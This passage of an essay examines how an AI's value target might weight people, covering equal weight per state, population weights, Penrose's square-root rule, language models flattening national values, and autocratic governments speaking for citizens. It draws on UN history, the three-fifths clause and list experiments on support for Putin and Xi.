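Equal weight for each state could give dual citizens too much influence. An Icelandic citizen has about 868 times the weight of an American. Someone with both passports could have a share in each country, half a share in each, or a free choice between them. Given the choice, anyone who wanted influence would choose Iceland. Some small states also sell citizenship. St Kitts and Nevis, which has 46,992 residents, has done so since 1984. If it divided its weight equally among citizens, about 47,000 buyers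 could take about half of it.

### Making more states

The state rule rewards anyone who can add states, just as the person rule rewards anyone who can add people (as Dr. Evil did with his copies). If one of 193 states splits into k parts and the UN admits them all, the parts together have k/(192 + k) of the weight.

The Soviet Union tried to get a separate UN seat for each of its republics while the organization was still being planned. In January 1944, the Communist Party's central committee decided to give each republic its own foreign ministry. In the internal planning that followed, the Soviet diplomat Solomon Lozovsky proposed that all 16 republics join the UN separately. Geoffrey Roberts, in *A League of Their Own*, a history of the Soviet part in founding the UN, finds it hard to believe that Stalin meant to give the republics much real freedom in foreign policy. But when Stalin edited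 the speech in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, explained the change to the committee, he cut a sentence that required the republics to follow the Union's line.

Soviet diplomats raised the idea that summer at Dumbarton Oaks, the Washington conference that drafted a plan for the UN. Roberts reports that the Americans were so afraid of publicity that they labelled it the "X-matter". In *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*, the American delegate Edward Stettinius records telling the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, that his suggestion was out of order and might endanger the talks. Gromyko agreed not to mention it again during the conference.

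Molotov made a smaller request at Yalta on 7 February 1945. According to the *Bohlen Minutes*, kept by Roosevelt's interpreter Charles Bohlen, he asked for "three or at least two" seats, for Ukraine, Byelorussia (now Belarus) and Lithuania. He cited their size and war losses, and compared them to British dominions such as Canada, which already took part in world affairs separately. Roosevelt worried that extra votes for large countries would undermine "the thesis of one vote for each member". Churchill was sympathetic, saying that the Soviets had one voice while the British side had several and a smaller population, "if only white people were considered".

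In the protocol reproduced in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, Britain and the United States promised to support seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia. Roosevelt then feared trouble in the Senate because the United States would have only one vote. Sohn notes in *Multiple Representation in International Assemblies* that the Americans reserved the right to claim three votes for themselves and their possessions. Churchill replied to Roosevelt, in *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*, that the United States should propose how to express its equality with the others. Stalin was also willing to grant the extra votes, but the Americans eventually decided to ask for only one in total, according to a note in the US State Department's *Exchange of notes*. At the founding conference in San Francisco, the Soviet demand for three votes passed without public dissent, according to Time's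 *International* pages.

With those seats, the Soviet Union had three of the 51 original members, or 5.9%, compared with 2.0% if it had held a single seat. Seating all 16 republics would have given it about a quarter. Time magazine wrote then that extra votes in an "impotent assembly" would make no real difference. Extra votes would make a difference in a value target, because each share of the weight enters every comparison the AI makes, so a government would have more reason to split its state than Stalin had.

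Designers could admit only states that are really independent. In 1945, that test would have excluded Ukraine and Byelorussia from the United Nations, but also India, a founding member still under British rule. Stalin argued at Yalta that India was no more independent than the Soviet republics. India became independent in 1947 and the two republics in 1991, so a strict test would have excluded states that later met it.

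Splitting a country can make the weights more or less equal between persons. If India's 28 federal states all joined separately in its place, they would have 28/220 of the weight, or 12.7%, which is still less than India's 17.8% share of the world's population. If San Marino's nine municipalities did the same, its 33,605 people would have 4.5% of the weight. A large country could fairly say that splitting corrected a distortion, so its application would be hard to refuse on principle.

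A fixed list, closed before anyone knew its purpose, would prevent further splitting. It would also make the effects of past mergers and break-ups permanent. The six UN members that were once parts of Yugoslavia have six shares for about 18 million people, while Germany has one share for 83.6 million, because the two German states, both UN members, merged in 1990.

### How few people could hold 1%

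Buying or capturing an existing state may be easier than creating a new one. Tuvalu and Nauru, the two least populous members, have 9,362 and 12,101 people. Together they would have

2 ÷ 193 ≈ 1.04% of the weight, with 9,362 + 12,101 = 21,463 people

Under the person rule, 1% of the weight belongs to 83 million people. Under equal weight for each state, if governments speak for their states, a hostile group would need to win over only 19 legislators in Tuvalu and Nauru, rather than all 21,463 islanders. Tuvalu's parliament has 16 members and Nauru's has 19, so bare majorities are 9 and 10.

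Giving each state equal weight makes the danger from a small group much worse if the AI uses a bad fallback. If Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, two hostile governments are enough to make the expected value of the lottery over dictators negative, and those could be the governments of Tuvalu and Nauru. If Hell is h times as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery with only one hostile state is worth (192 − h)/193, which is negative once h exceeds 192. At that level, one hostile government has the same effect as 43 million people who want Hell would have under the person rule.

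A plain sum is safer because two hostile states could get their way only if each wanted an outcome more than 95 times as strongly as each of the other 191 opposed it. Such a gap is possible when the victims have no weight and most governments are indifferent to them.

The state rule offers some protection against cruel people who are scattered. If 83 million of them were spread across all countries in proportion to population, they would make up about 1% of each country and would probably control no government. If governments spoke for their states, this group could have no weight, instead of the 1% it would have under the person rule. But a group that knew the rule in advance could gather in one small country, or buy its passports.

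Designers could set a minimum population. Requiring a million people would remove 37 of the 193 UN members, including Iceland and Luxembourg, and leave everyone in those countries without weight unless they joined a larger unit. The two smallest remaining states, Djibouti and Mauritius, would together have 1.3% of the weight with 2.5 million people. Setting a minimum also means accepting that a state's weight should depend on its population, at least for the smallest states.

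## National weights scaled by population

The population rule weights each state in proportion to its population, which is the natural choice if weight should depend on population at all. India would have 17.8% of the weight and Tuvalu about 0.0001%. Their people would have the same totals under the person rule, but grouping people by nation leaves the result unchanged only if the designers fill in each nation's entry in one particular way.

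### When the two rules agree

Suppose nation s has nₛ of the world's N people. Its entry for an outcome x is the average of its citizens' scores, uₚ(x), all on a common scale. The AI then maximizes

W(x) = Σₛ (nₛ/N) × (1/nₛ) × Σₚ uₚ(x)

W(x) = (1/N) × Σₛ Σₚ uₚ(x)

where p runs over the people of s. Multiplying an average by the number of people gives back the total, so nₛ cancels. The second line is the person rule, and it would come out the same if the designers sorted people by birthday instead of nationality. Pollsters use this arithmetic when they turn national surveys into a figure for the world.

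Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a weighted sum of this kind and defend it by citing Harsanyi's theorem. They describe each person by a list of numbers recording how much the person cares about each feature of an outcome. Their AI follows the weighted average of everyone's lists, and averaging within nations first would not change that overall average.

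Treating each nation as a bloc is the most visible way to break the equality between persons. If a nation's whole weight goes to the position that most of its people favour, the AI counts the minority as if they agreed with the majority.

Rescaling each nation separately can have the same effect. Suppose two nations have 100 people each, and every person prefers either X or Y by 1 point. The first nation is unanimous for X, so its averages for the two options differ by 1. The second has 55 people for Y and 45 for X, so its averages differ by only 0.1. Over all 200 people, X wins by 100 − 10 = 90 points. But if the designers stretch each nation's averages so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, the second nation's gap grows from 0.1 to 1 and the nations tie. With only two options, this rescaling turns every nation into a bloc, even though the original averages were accurate.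 The designers can avoid this by putting each person's scores on the common scale before averaging.

The proof also depends on adding people's scores. Some designers might prefer to multiply them, because a product is close to zero if anyone's score is, and this protects the worst-off. Suppose the two people in a nation score one outcome at 0.9 and 0.1, and another at 0.5 each. Both outcomes average 0.5, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. An AI that receives only the averages can't tell the outcomes apart, so the protection is lost. The designers could instead enter the nation's geometric mean (here, the square root of the product) and raise it to the power of the population, which recovers the product of people's scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues also study AIs that maximize a sum subject to a limit on the harm to any individual. An AI can't tell from a national average whether an outcome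 respects that limit.

Finally, each nation's entry has to come from its citizens. If a spokesman enters values other than theirs, the AI weights those values by the nation's population. In China's case, the spokesman's values would have 17% of the world's weight.

### Three countries and two futures

Country A has 100 people, of whom 51 want future X and 49 want future Y. Country B has 60 people and country C has 10, and all of them want Y. Everyone cares equally about the choice.

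| Rule | Weight for X | Weight for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Every person counts the same | 51 | 119 |
| Blocs weighted by population | 100 | 70 |
| Blocs with equal weight | 1 | 2 |
| Blocs weighted by the square root of population | 10 | 10.9 |
| Population weights, with A's weight divided 51 to 49 | 51 | 119 |

Seventy per cent of the people want Y, but population-weighted blocs choose X. The 49 people in A who want Y in effect count towards X. If just two people in A switched from X to Y, all 100 units of A's weight would move to Y.

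Dividing A's weight between X and Y according to its residents' preferences gives the same result as counting persons equally. So does using A's average preference, which favours X by only 0.02 points. Multiplied by A's 100 people, that average gives X 2 points, against 70 for Y from the other countries. Y wins by 68, the same margin as in the count of persons, 119 to 51.

Giving each state equal weight also selects Y here, but only because C happens to favor Y. If C's 10 people wanted X, the states would choose X by 2 to 1, although 109 of the 170 people wanted Y.

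Blocs also reduce the number of people who could outweigh everyone else. With population weights, bare majorities in countries that together hold just over half of the world's population would be enough, or a little over a quarter of humanity. With equal weight for each state, bare majorities in the 97 least populous states would be enough, or about 1.7% of humanity.

### Penrose's square root

Delegations to international bodies usually can't split their votes, so designers who copied those bodies would have each nation vote as a bloc. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, worked out in 1946 how to weight blocs so that every citizen has the same chance of deciding the result.

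Suppose a country has n = 2j + 1 people who each vote yes or no by an independent toss of a fair coin, and its whole weight goes to the majority. One person's vote decides the country's position only if the other 2j people split evenly. The chance of that is

(2j)! ÷ (j! × j! × 2²ʲ) ≈ 1/√(πj) ≈ √(2/(πn))

The first expression divides the number of even splits by the number of ways 2j coins can fall. The approximation uses Stirling's formula for factorials. Under these assumptions, a Tuvaluan would have about 1 chance in 121 of deciding Tuvalu's position, and an Indian about 1 in 48,000 of deciding India's. In a country with four times as many people, each person has half the chance.

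To affect the final result, a citizen has to decide her country's position, and her country has to decide the vote. Her power is therefore

√(2/(πn)) × (her country's power)

Citizens of all countries have equal voting power if each country's power is proportional to √n, where n is its population. Weights proportional to n give citizens of large countries too much power. If a country's power roughly matches its weight, an Indian would have about √157,700 ≈ 397 times the power of a Tuvaluan. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* quotes Penrose's objection that such a system "would tend to favour large countries".

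A country's power can differ from its weight, however. A country with 51% of the weight wins every simple majority vote, so it has all the power. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) deals with this by adjusting the share of the weight that a proposal needs to pass. In one of its examples, one state has eight times the population of each of the others. It outweighs any seven of them together under proportional weights, but any three together outweigh it under square-root weights, which give it √8 ≈ 2.83 times the weight of each.

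For the 193 members of the United Nations, the square roots of population (in millions) add up to about 832. India's is √1,476.6 ≈ 38.4, which gives it 4.6% of the weight.

| Country | Linear weight | Square-root weight | Weight of one person under square-root weights (person rule = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.26 |
| China | 17.0% | 4.5% | 0.27 |
| United States | 4.2% | 2.2% | 0.53 |
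| Iceland | 0.005% | 0.08% | 15.7 |

The last column gives each person's weight if a country's weight is shared equally among its people, and it shows why square-root weights suit only bloc voting. If the AI applied them to national averages, an Icelander's values would count about 61 times as much as an Indian's, and there would be no bloc voting to correct for.

Square-root weights also bring back the incentive to split states. Dividing a country into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by √k, so 28 equal parts of India would together have 5.3 times India's weight. Under linear weights, splitting a country doesn't change its total weight.

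### When people make up their minds together

Penrose's result depends on the assumption that people vote independently, as if each tossed a fair coin. With n such voters, the majority's margin averages about √(2n/π), which for India's 1.48 billion people is about 31,000. Real electorates are almost never that evenly divided. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was considered close, at 51.9% to 48.1%, but the margin was 1.27 million votes, while coin tosses would have given an average of about 4,600.

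People in the same country share news, schools and institutions, which push many of them toward the same views. Suppose each country leans one way or the other on each question, typically by 2 percentage points, and its citizens otherwise decide independently. In a country of n people, the lean adds about 0.02n to the margin and their independent choices add about √n. The lean adds more once n passes 2,500, which is less than the population of Tuvalu. For large countries, the margin is therefore almost exactly proportional to population, and so are the best weights.

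*The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) proves which weights keep the "democracy deficit" small on average. This deficit is the gap between the result in a council of states and the result of a vote by the whole public, and no set of weights can always reduce it to zero. Weights proportional to the square root of population keep it small if voters are independent, and weights proportional to population do so if a shared bias moves the voters within each country. If the bias also crosses borders, almost any weights do about equally well in large populations.

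Election results favour weights nearly proportional to population. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, a 2004 study by Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi, suggests setting weights by raising the number of voters to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5. India would have about 1,600 times Iceland's weight, compared with 3,670 times under linear weights and 61 times under square-root weights. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) concludes that Penrose's square-root rule "lacks robustness". The main reason to doubt the rule here is that it assumes people vote independently of one another.

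### The best weight for a nation's vote

*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) explains how both kinds of weights can be right. In its model, each country has one representative who votes for or against a change, and the goal is to maximize everyone's total benefit. A country's best weight is then the expected surplus of support behind its vote. If 62% of its people favour the side it votes for and 38% favour the other, the surplus is 24% of its population.

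Their simplest example has two countries with one person each and a third with three people. Each person chooses between two options by an independent coin toss, gaining 1 if their choice wins and losing 1 if it loses. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 let the third country's majority decide everything, and the expected total benefit is 1.5. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, because the majority among three people choosing at random outnumbers the minority by an average of only 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the other, and the expected benefit rises to 1.75. A direct vote of all five people would raise it to 1.875.

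Barberà and Jackson connect weights with population by dividing each country into blocks of people who always agree, such as farmers or union members, while different blocks decide independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights approach the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and the best weights are proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson suspect the truth lies in between, since Malta surely has more than one block but fewer than Germany. The European Union's dispute over voting weights was partly about which assumption is closer to the facts.

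Weights that maximize total benefit do not benefit everyone equally. In the version where every country has the same number of blocks, people in larger countries do at least as well on average as people in smaller ones, and usually better. A country's best weight also depends on how closely its representative follows the public's preferences. A large country whose dictator ignores those preferences when voting should have less weight than a small country with a responsive representative.

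These weights make up for information that a yes-or-no vote leaves out. Country A's vote for X looks like the support of 100 people, but X's supporters there outnumber its opponents by a surplus of only 2. An AI that knew this could use 2 as A's weight on that question, and Y would win by 70 to 2. But to calculate the surplus for every question, the AI would have to know what A's people want, and then it could add up their preferences directly.

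### How alike are compatriots?

Treating a country as a bloc discards less when its people agree with one another. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that used the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which measures four values, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Depending on the value, only 16–21% of the variation was between countries, and the rest was within them.

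If 20% of the variation in scores lies between countries and 80% within them, the scores of two countries whose averages differ by a typical amount overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the country with the lower average would outscore a random person from the other in about 31% of pairs. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have more in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away, at least in work values.

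The figures are rough. Each data point was the average for a sample, which hides disagreement within it. Some of the variation within countries may reflect whom the researchers studied. The respondents, who averaged 29 years of age and 14 years of education, were not typical of humanity. Studies of individual answers find even smaller differences between countries. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which country explained only 1–7% of the variation.

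Answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion and morals, also vary widely. In the 14-country sample used in *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), the most common answer accounted for only about half of responses. Researchers disagree about how much nationality explains people's values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) contrasts Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, with Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend nations as powerful cultural units.

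Both sides could be right, since averages over millions of people can differ reliably between countries even when individuals' values overlap. Variation within countries is a strong objection to treating each country as a bloc, but not to using national averages on a common scale, because differences between compatriots cancel in those averages just as they would in a sum over persons.

Dividing countries into regions may not produce uniform groups either. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs, such as gifts for new parents. There was a clear answer within each region for 132 of the questions, but all five regions gave the same answer to only 52 of these (39.4%). For most of the 132, a single "Indian" answer would have been wrong in at least one region. The study had only five participants per region, so it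 can't measure India's diversity precisely, and customs are not the same as values.

### National averages in language models

A designer might ask a language model to estimate what each nation values. Recent studies suggest that the model would make nations look too similar, and often too united internally. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares the estimates of four models with survey answers about 150 scenarios. The models' estimates varied between societies only 47–54% as much as the survey averages did.

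A model whose answers drift toward a global average can look accurate for a country that happens to be close to that average. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), India at first appears to be the country whose values the models match best for this reason. A country far from the average would lose more from the same drift, even if its weight were exactly proportional to its population.

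Training a model to match national surveys can make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues trained six small models on World Values Survey answers and had them play people from different countries. The models' answers moved closer to those of the people they were imitating, but the simulated people from different countries disagreed less with each other. A score for this disagreement fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 for every model, compared with 37.9 for real people. The trained models had learned to favour common answers, roughly as a bloc does.

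In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared agreement among survey respondents within countries with agreement in the answers ten models gave on those countries' behalf. In ethnically diverse countries, the models' answers showed more consensus than the respondents' on 10 of 12 topics, including corruption and religion. The exceptions were ethical values and happiness.

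More detail about each person does not necessarily improve a model's estimates. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. With only a person's age, birth year and gender, the models produced country averages that had almost no correlation with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, but richer profiles brought no consistent improvement, and the models could hardly predict individual attitudes. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate national figures than any version of the models. Larger models may do better, but a good national average would not show that a model represented individuals accurately.

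Wightman and colleagues used the same survey to ask whose values ten commercial models share. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how closely individuals agreed with a model, about as much as, or more than, 15 personal characteristics combined. For most of the models, country mattered much less on questions about abstract personal values. These percentages measure agreement with the models, not how much people's values differ between countries.

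The researchers chose not to adjust for population, so that large countries would not drive the results. A country's influence on the pooled figures therefore depends largely on its number of survey respondents. This weighting matches neither the person rule nor the state rule.

Better information about individuals would make national averages less necessary. Wang cites work by Park and colleagues, who built a simulated agent for each respondent from that person's interview or survey answers. The agents matched respondents' answers 82–86% as well as the respondents reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

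## When an authoritarian government speaks for its citizens

Interviews and surveys can show what a nation's people value only if researchers are free to ask and people answer honestly. In much of the world, neither condition holds. Designers who weight nations might therefore take each nation's values from its government, which is the most obvious spokesman and the most likely to claim that role. The more people live under governments they can't remove, the more this distorts the value target.

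### How much weight would autocrats control?

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates governments every year using the judgments of thousands of experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Thirty-five of the autocracies, including China and Saudi Arabia, are closed, which means that citizens can't choose between parties in elections for the country's leadership. The other 57, including Russia and India, hold multiparty elections that V-Dem considers too unfair to count as democratic.

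| How the AI assigns weight | Rulers of all 92 autocracies | Rulers of the 35 closed autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to each state, with governments as spokesmen | 51% | 20% |
| By population, with governments as spokesmen | 74% | 28% |
| Equally to each person | 0.0011% | 0.0004% |

The last row supposes that 1,000 people run each autocracy. If every person had equal weight, those 92,000 people would together have about 0.0011% of the total. The entire Chinese Communist Party, with about 100 million members, would have only 1.2%, and the members need not agree with their leaders. If governments spoke for nations in proportion to population, China's leaders would control 17.0%.

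Weighting nations by population gives autocratic governments considerably more influence than weighting nations equally, even though it looks more democratic than giving Tuvalu the same weight as India. This is because four of the world's five most populous countries (India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan) are autocracies by V-Dem's measure.

The figure for states is approximate because V-Dem's list differs from the UN's. V-Dem includes a few territories that are not UN members, such as Hong Kong, and leaves out about twenty of the smallest members, most of them democracies. On the UN's list, the autocratic share would be somewhat below half. Some governments are also hard to classify, so Nord and colleagues put the number of autocracies between 84 and 105, or 47% to 59% of the states they rate.

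If weight follows population, India's classification matters more than all of that uncertainty. India's government rejects the label of autocracy. If India counted as a democracy, the autocratic share of the world's people would fall from 74% to about 56%, while the autocratic share of states would fall by less than one percentage point.

These governments would disagree with one another. India and Pakistan, for example, have fought several wars, and the values they gave an AI would often conflict. The figures measure how many people would have someone else's values recorded as their own, with little chance to object.

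If governments speak for their nations, an AI's value target depends partly on when its designers set it. Half of humanity lived in autocracies in 2005, compared with 74% in 2025. A coup shortly before the designers set the target could decide what the AI pursues on behalf of millions of people indefinitely. If each person counted equally instead, a coup would not change anyone's weight, though it might change what people dare to say.

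### The three-fifths clause

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 also had to decide whether people without a say should add to the weight of those who ruled them. They based each state's seats in the House of Representatives on its free population plus three-fifths of the people enslaved there.

Delegates from slave states wanted to count enslaved people in full, and opponents of slavery wanted to leave them out, because the extra seats would go to slaveholders' states. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania objected, "Are they men? Then make them Citizens and let them vote." The three-fifths fraction, which people often remember as an insult to the enslaved, gave slaveholders' states fewer seats than a full count would have.

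The census of 1790 shows how much the clause was worth. Virginia had 454,983 free people and 292,627 enslaved people. Pennsylvania had nearly as many free people, 430,636, but only 3,737 enslaved people. Congress gave each state one seat for every 33,000 people, ignoring remainders, so Pennsylvania got 13 seats. Virginia's population for this purpose was

454,983 + ⅗ × 292,627 ≈ 630,559

which gave it 19 seats. It would have had 13 if only free people had counted and 22 if everyone had.

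The three-fifths clause of the US Constitution counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved people toward its seats in the House, which gave Virginia extra representatives who could vote on slavery itself. An AI that weighted governments by population would go further. It would count every citizen of an autocracy in full and give all of that weight to the rulers, who could use it against those citizens.

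The incentives are also similar. A slave state gained seats when its enslaved population grew, however badly it treated enslaved people, and the Constitution prevented Congress from banning their import before 1808. A government that speaks for its people would have the same weight whether it consulted them or imprisoned them. It would lose weight if they fled before the count, so it would have a new reason to close its borders.

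The analogy fails in other respects. The law treated enslaved people as property, and slaveholders' interests were directly opposed to theirs. An authoritarian government may share many aims with its citizens, such as keeping foreign armies out, and some of these governments have substantial genuine support. Free women and children also counted toward their state's seats without voting, and they counted in full.

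Americans could also correct the mistake, although it took a civil war before the Fourteenth Amendment replaced the three-fifths clause in 1868. People whose government had misrepresented them to a very powerful AI might have no way to change its target afterwards.

### What people tell pollsters

An authoritarian government can claim that its citizens agree with it, and polls often seem to support this, but people who disapprove may be afraid to say so. Researchers have tried to address this problem with list experiments, which let people express an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer.

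The researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees a list of three items, and the other sees the same list with a sensitive fourth item. Each person says how many items they agree with, but not which ones. The difference between the groups' average answers is an estimate of the share of people who agree with the fourth item.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin’s Popularity Real?*, used this method in Russia. When interviewers asked directly in January 2015, 86% of respondents said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities. Other questions in the survey asked how many politicians on a list people supported. The average was 1.11 for a list of three politicians and 1.92 for the same list with Putin added, so the estimate of his support was

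1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81%

The gap of five points was small enough to be chance. Most of Putin's support seemed to be real.

List experiments can overestimate support as well as underestimate it. A respondent who supports nobody on the list must answer "none", which reveals that he doesn't support Putin. If he is afraid, he may say "one" instead, and the estimate will be too high. Frye and colleagues calculated that in the worst case, where everyone who said "one" on the longer list really meant "none", Putin's support would have been only about 45%. They found this implausible, because it would mean that nobody in Russia supported only Putin among the politicians listed.

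The opposite error is artificial deflation, in which people undercount items when a list is longer. The researchers tested for it with Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about. His support was still nine points lower in the list estimate than in direct answers, a larger gap than Putin's in January.

In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their experiments as Russia became more repressive, and the gaps grew.

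| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% |

In 2021, the gap between the two methods was as large for Castro as for Putin, so it isn't proof that about a fifth of Russians were pretending to support Putin. Frye and colleagues found another large gap for Leonid Brezhnev, who had been dead for almost forty years. They tentatively conclude that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. Support for the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny was about 20% by either method. If the lists understated his support as well, he was more popular than Russians admitted.

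Three researchers at the University of Southern California found much larger differences in China. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with samples that roughly matched the census. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but support estimated from the lists was 65–70%. When asked directly, 85–89% agreed that China's system of government was best, compared with a little over half in the list estimates. Among people who said they would not protest against the government, only 8% gave fear as the reason, but the list results suggested that nearly 40% of all respondents were holding back out of fear.

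The researchers regard their estimates of support as upper bounds, since people might distrust even an anonymous list on a computer. The Russian results suggest the estimates could instead be too low. The Chinese lists consisted of statements rather than politicians' names, and when Frye's team used statements in 2022, their estimate of Castro's support was 31 points too low. A similar error could account for the whole drop in Xi's support.

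Deflation could not explain the answers about fear, because it should lower that estimate, and the estimate was much higher. Careless answering might explain both results, since random answers push every estimate towards 50%. This is less likely because the researchers got similar results after excluding respondents who seemed inattentive. On balance, there is good evidence that many Chinese people hide their opinions, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Other list experiments in China have found gaps from almost nothing to roughly 25 points.

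Even the highest approval figures don't justify letting a government speak for all its citizens. In June 2022, at the height of wartime enthusiasm, 16% of Russians did not tell the interviewer that they supported Putin, yet their weight would go to him if Russia counted as a single unit. Approval of a leader is also a poor guide to a person's values. A Russian who supports Putin may disagree with him about religion, abortion or what people owe to animals, all of which the value target would cover.

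### Who speaks for a state at the United Nations?

Designers who wanted to avoid judging governments might copy the way international law identifies them. Under its traditional test of effective control, a state's government is whoever actually runs the state. The American chief justice William Howard Taft applied this test in 1923 as arbitrator in a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica. He held that Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in a coup, had headed Costa Rica's government because he had controlled the country. Neither his breach of the constitution nor Britain's refusal to recognize him changed that.

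Treating whoever controls a country as its representative makes sense for debts and treaties, since a promise is worth little if the government making it can't carry it out. It makes much less sense for values. A government that controls the army and the ministries can act for the country, but that control gives it no special knowledge of what the people there want, and may make them too afraid to say.

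The UN has not followed the test consistently. Its General Assembly relies on a nine-member Credentials Committee to check that delegates have valid papers. The American Society of International Law's *Representation of Member States at the United Nations* distinguishes whether a delegate's papers are in order from whether a government represents its state. After Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936, the League of Nations avoided the harder second question by considering only the first. It gave the Ethiopian delegates the benefit of the doubt and let them stay.

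When two governments claim the same seat, the narrow question doesn't settle which one gets it, because each will have signed papers for its own delegate. From 1949 to 1971, the government in Taiwan held China's seat although the Communists ruled nearly all of China's people. The Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat for years after Vietnam drove them from power in 1979, despite having caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians. In both cases, a government without effective control kept the seat largely because other states disliked its rival.

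PassBlue's *The UN General Assembly Must Fix Myanmar’s Muddled Representation* (2022) argues that practice has improved since the early 1990s, with the Assembly favouring governments that have a democratic mandate and respect human rights. The article supports Myanmar's ousted government, and Afghanistan fits its account less well. When the Taliban first held power, from 1996 to 2001, the envoy of the government they had overthrown stayed at the UN, according to Dawn's *Afghan Taliban administration, Myanmar junta not allowed into UN for now*. That government had come to power through civil war rather than a national election.

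The army took power in Myanmar in February 2021, and the Taliban retook Kabul that August. Both new regimes tried to replace their countries' UN envoys. According to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*, the Assembly postponed the decision that December without a vote. It has kept postponing it, and the envoys of the fallen governments have kept their places. Andisha (2026) notes in *A System Working* that the Taliban still had no seat after five years. The dispute was continuing in November 2026, according to Rahmati (2026) in *Afghanistan Marks 80 Years of UN Membership*.

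The committee postponed Myanmar's case again on 2 December 2026. DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) lists the committee's members as the United States, China, Russia, the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu. The regime wants to replace the ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, with a former colonel. More than 190 civil society groups from Myanmar welcomed the result, saying it reflected the people's will.

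Postponing the decision works tolerably well at the UN, where a seat is mostly a chance to speak and the committee can reconsider every year. But an AI's designers would eventually have to choose some set of values for Myanmar and Afghanistan, which together have about 100 million people. If they accepted whoever controls the country, the Taliban would supply the values of Afghan women, who are barred from secondary school and university under its rule. Following the committee would mean taking the values from governments that fell in 2021 and have not stood for election since.

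Myanmar's ousted government would also represent the Rohingya poorly. Most Rohingya could not vote in the election that gave it a mandate, and in 2019 its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, defended the country against the charge of genocide at the International Court of Justice. DVB reports that the court ruled on the genocide case in November 2026, and the groups that welcomed the ambassador's survival also urged the UN to protect the Rohingya.

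### Extrapolating past the government

CEV avoids the choice between rival governments by starting from what the citizens themselves want. Its condition "if they knew more" is also supposed to deal with censorship. If a man opposes a protest movement only because state television falsely told him that foreign agents run it, the AI corrects that belief and works out what he would then want.

Two studies suggest that such corrections would matter. In a survey experiment with 2,236 people, *Political fact-checking and its effects on public attitudes* (Xiang and Neo) found that false good news about China's economy and air pollution improved opinions of the government. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (Fisman, Li and Miao, 2025) showed people short videos about a proposed Chinese security law and then let them send comments to the government. About 11% were willing to send critical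 comments without a persuasive video, compared with about 7% after nationalist videos and about 18% after critical ones. These figures measure what people were willing to tell the government, so private opinions may have changed by more or less.

Ending censorship would not be enough to undo its effects. Two economists gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked websites. Many never used them, and hardly any of the others read foreign news. When the economists also encouraged students to visit a foreign news site for a few months, the students kept reading it afterwards, and their beliefs and political attitudes changed. People who grow up with censorship may not look for what they are missing. An AI that told them only what they asked would leave much of censorship's effect in place, whereas CEV would supply the knowledge even if they didn't ask for it.

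Values are harder to deal with than beliefs. Suppose a woman has learned from school and television that loyalty to the nation's leader is the highest virtue, and she remains loyal even though she knows all the facts about how he governs. If the AI keeps her loyalty, the regime has in effect written part of the value target through the person rule. If the AI removes it, the designers have decided that some of her values aren't really hers.

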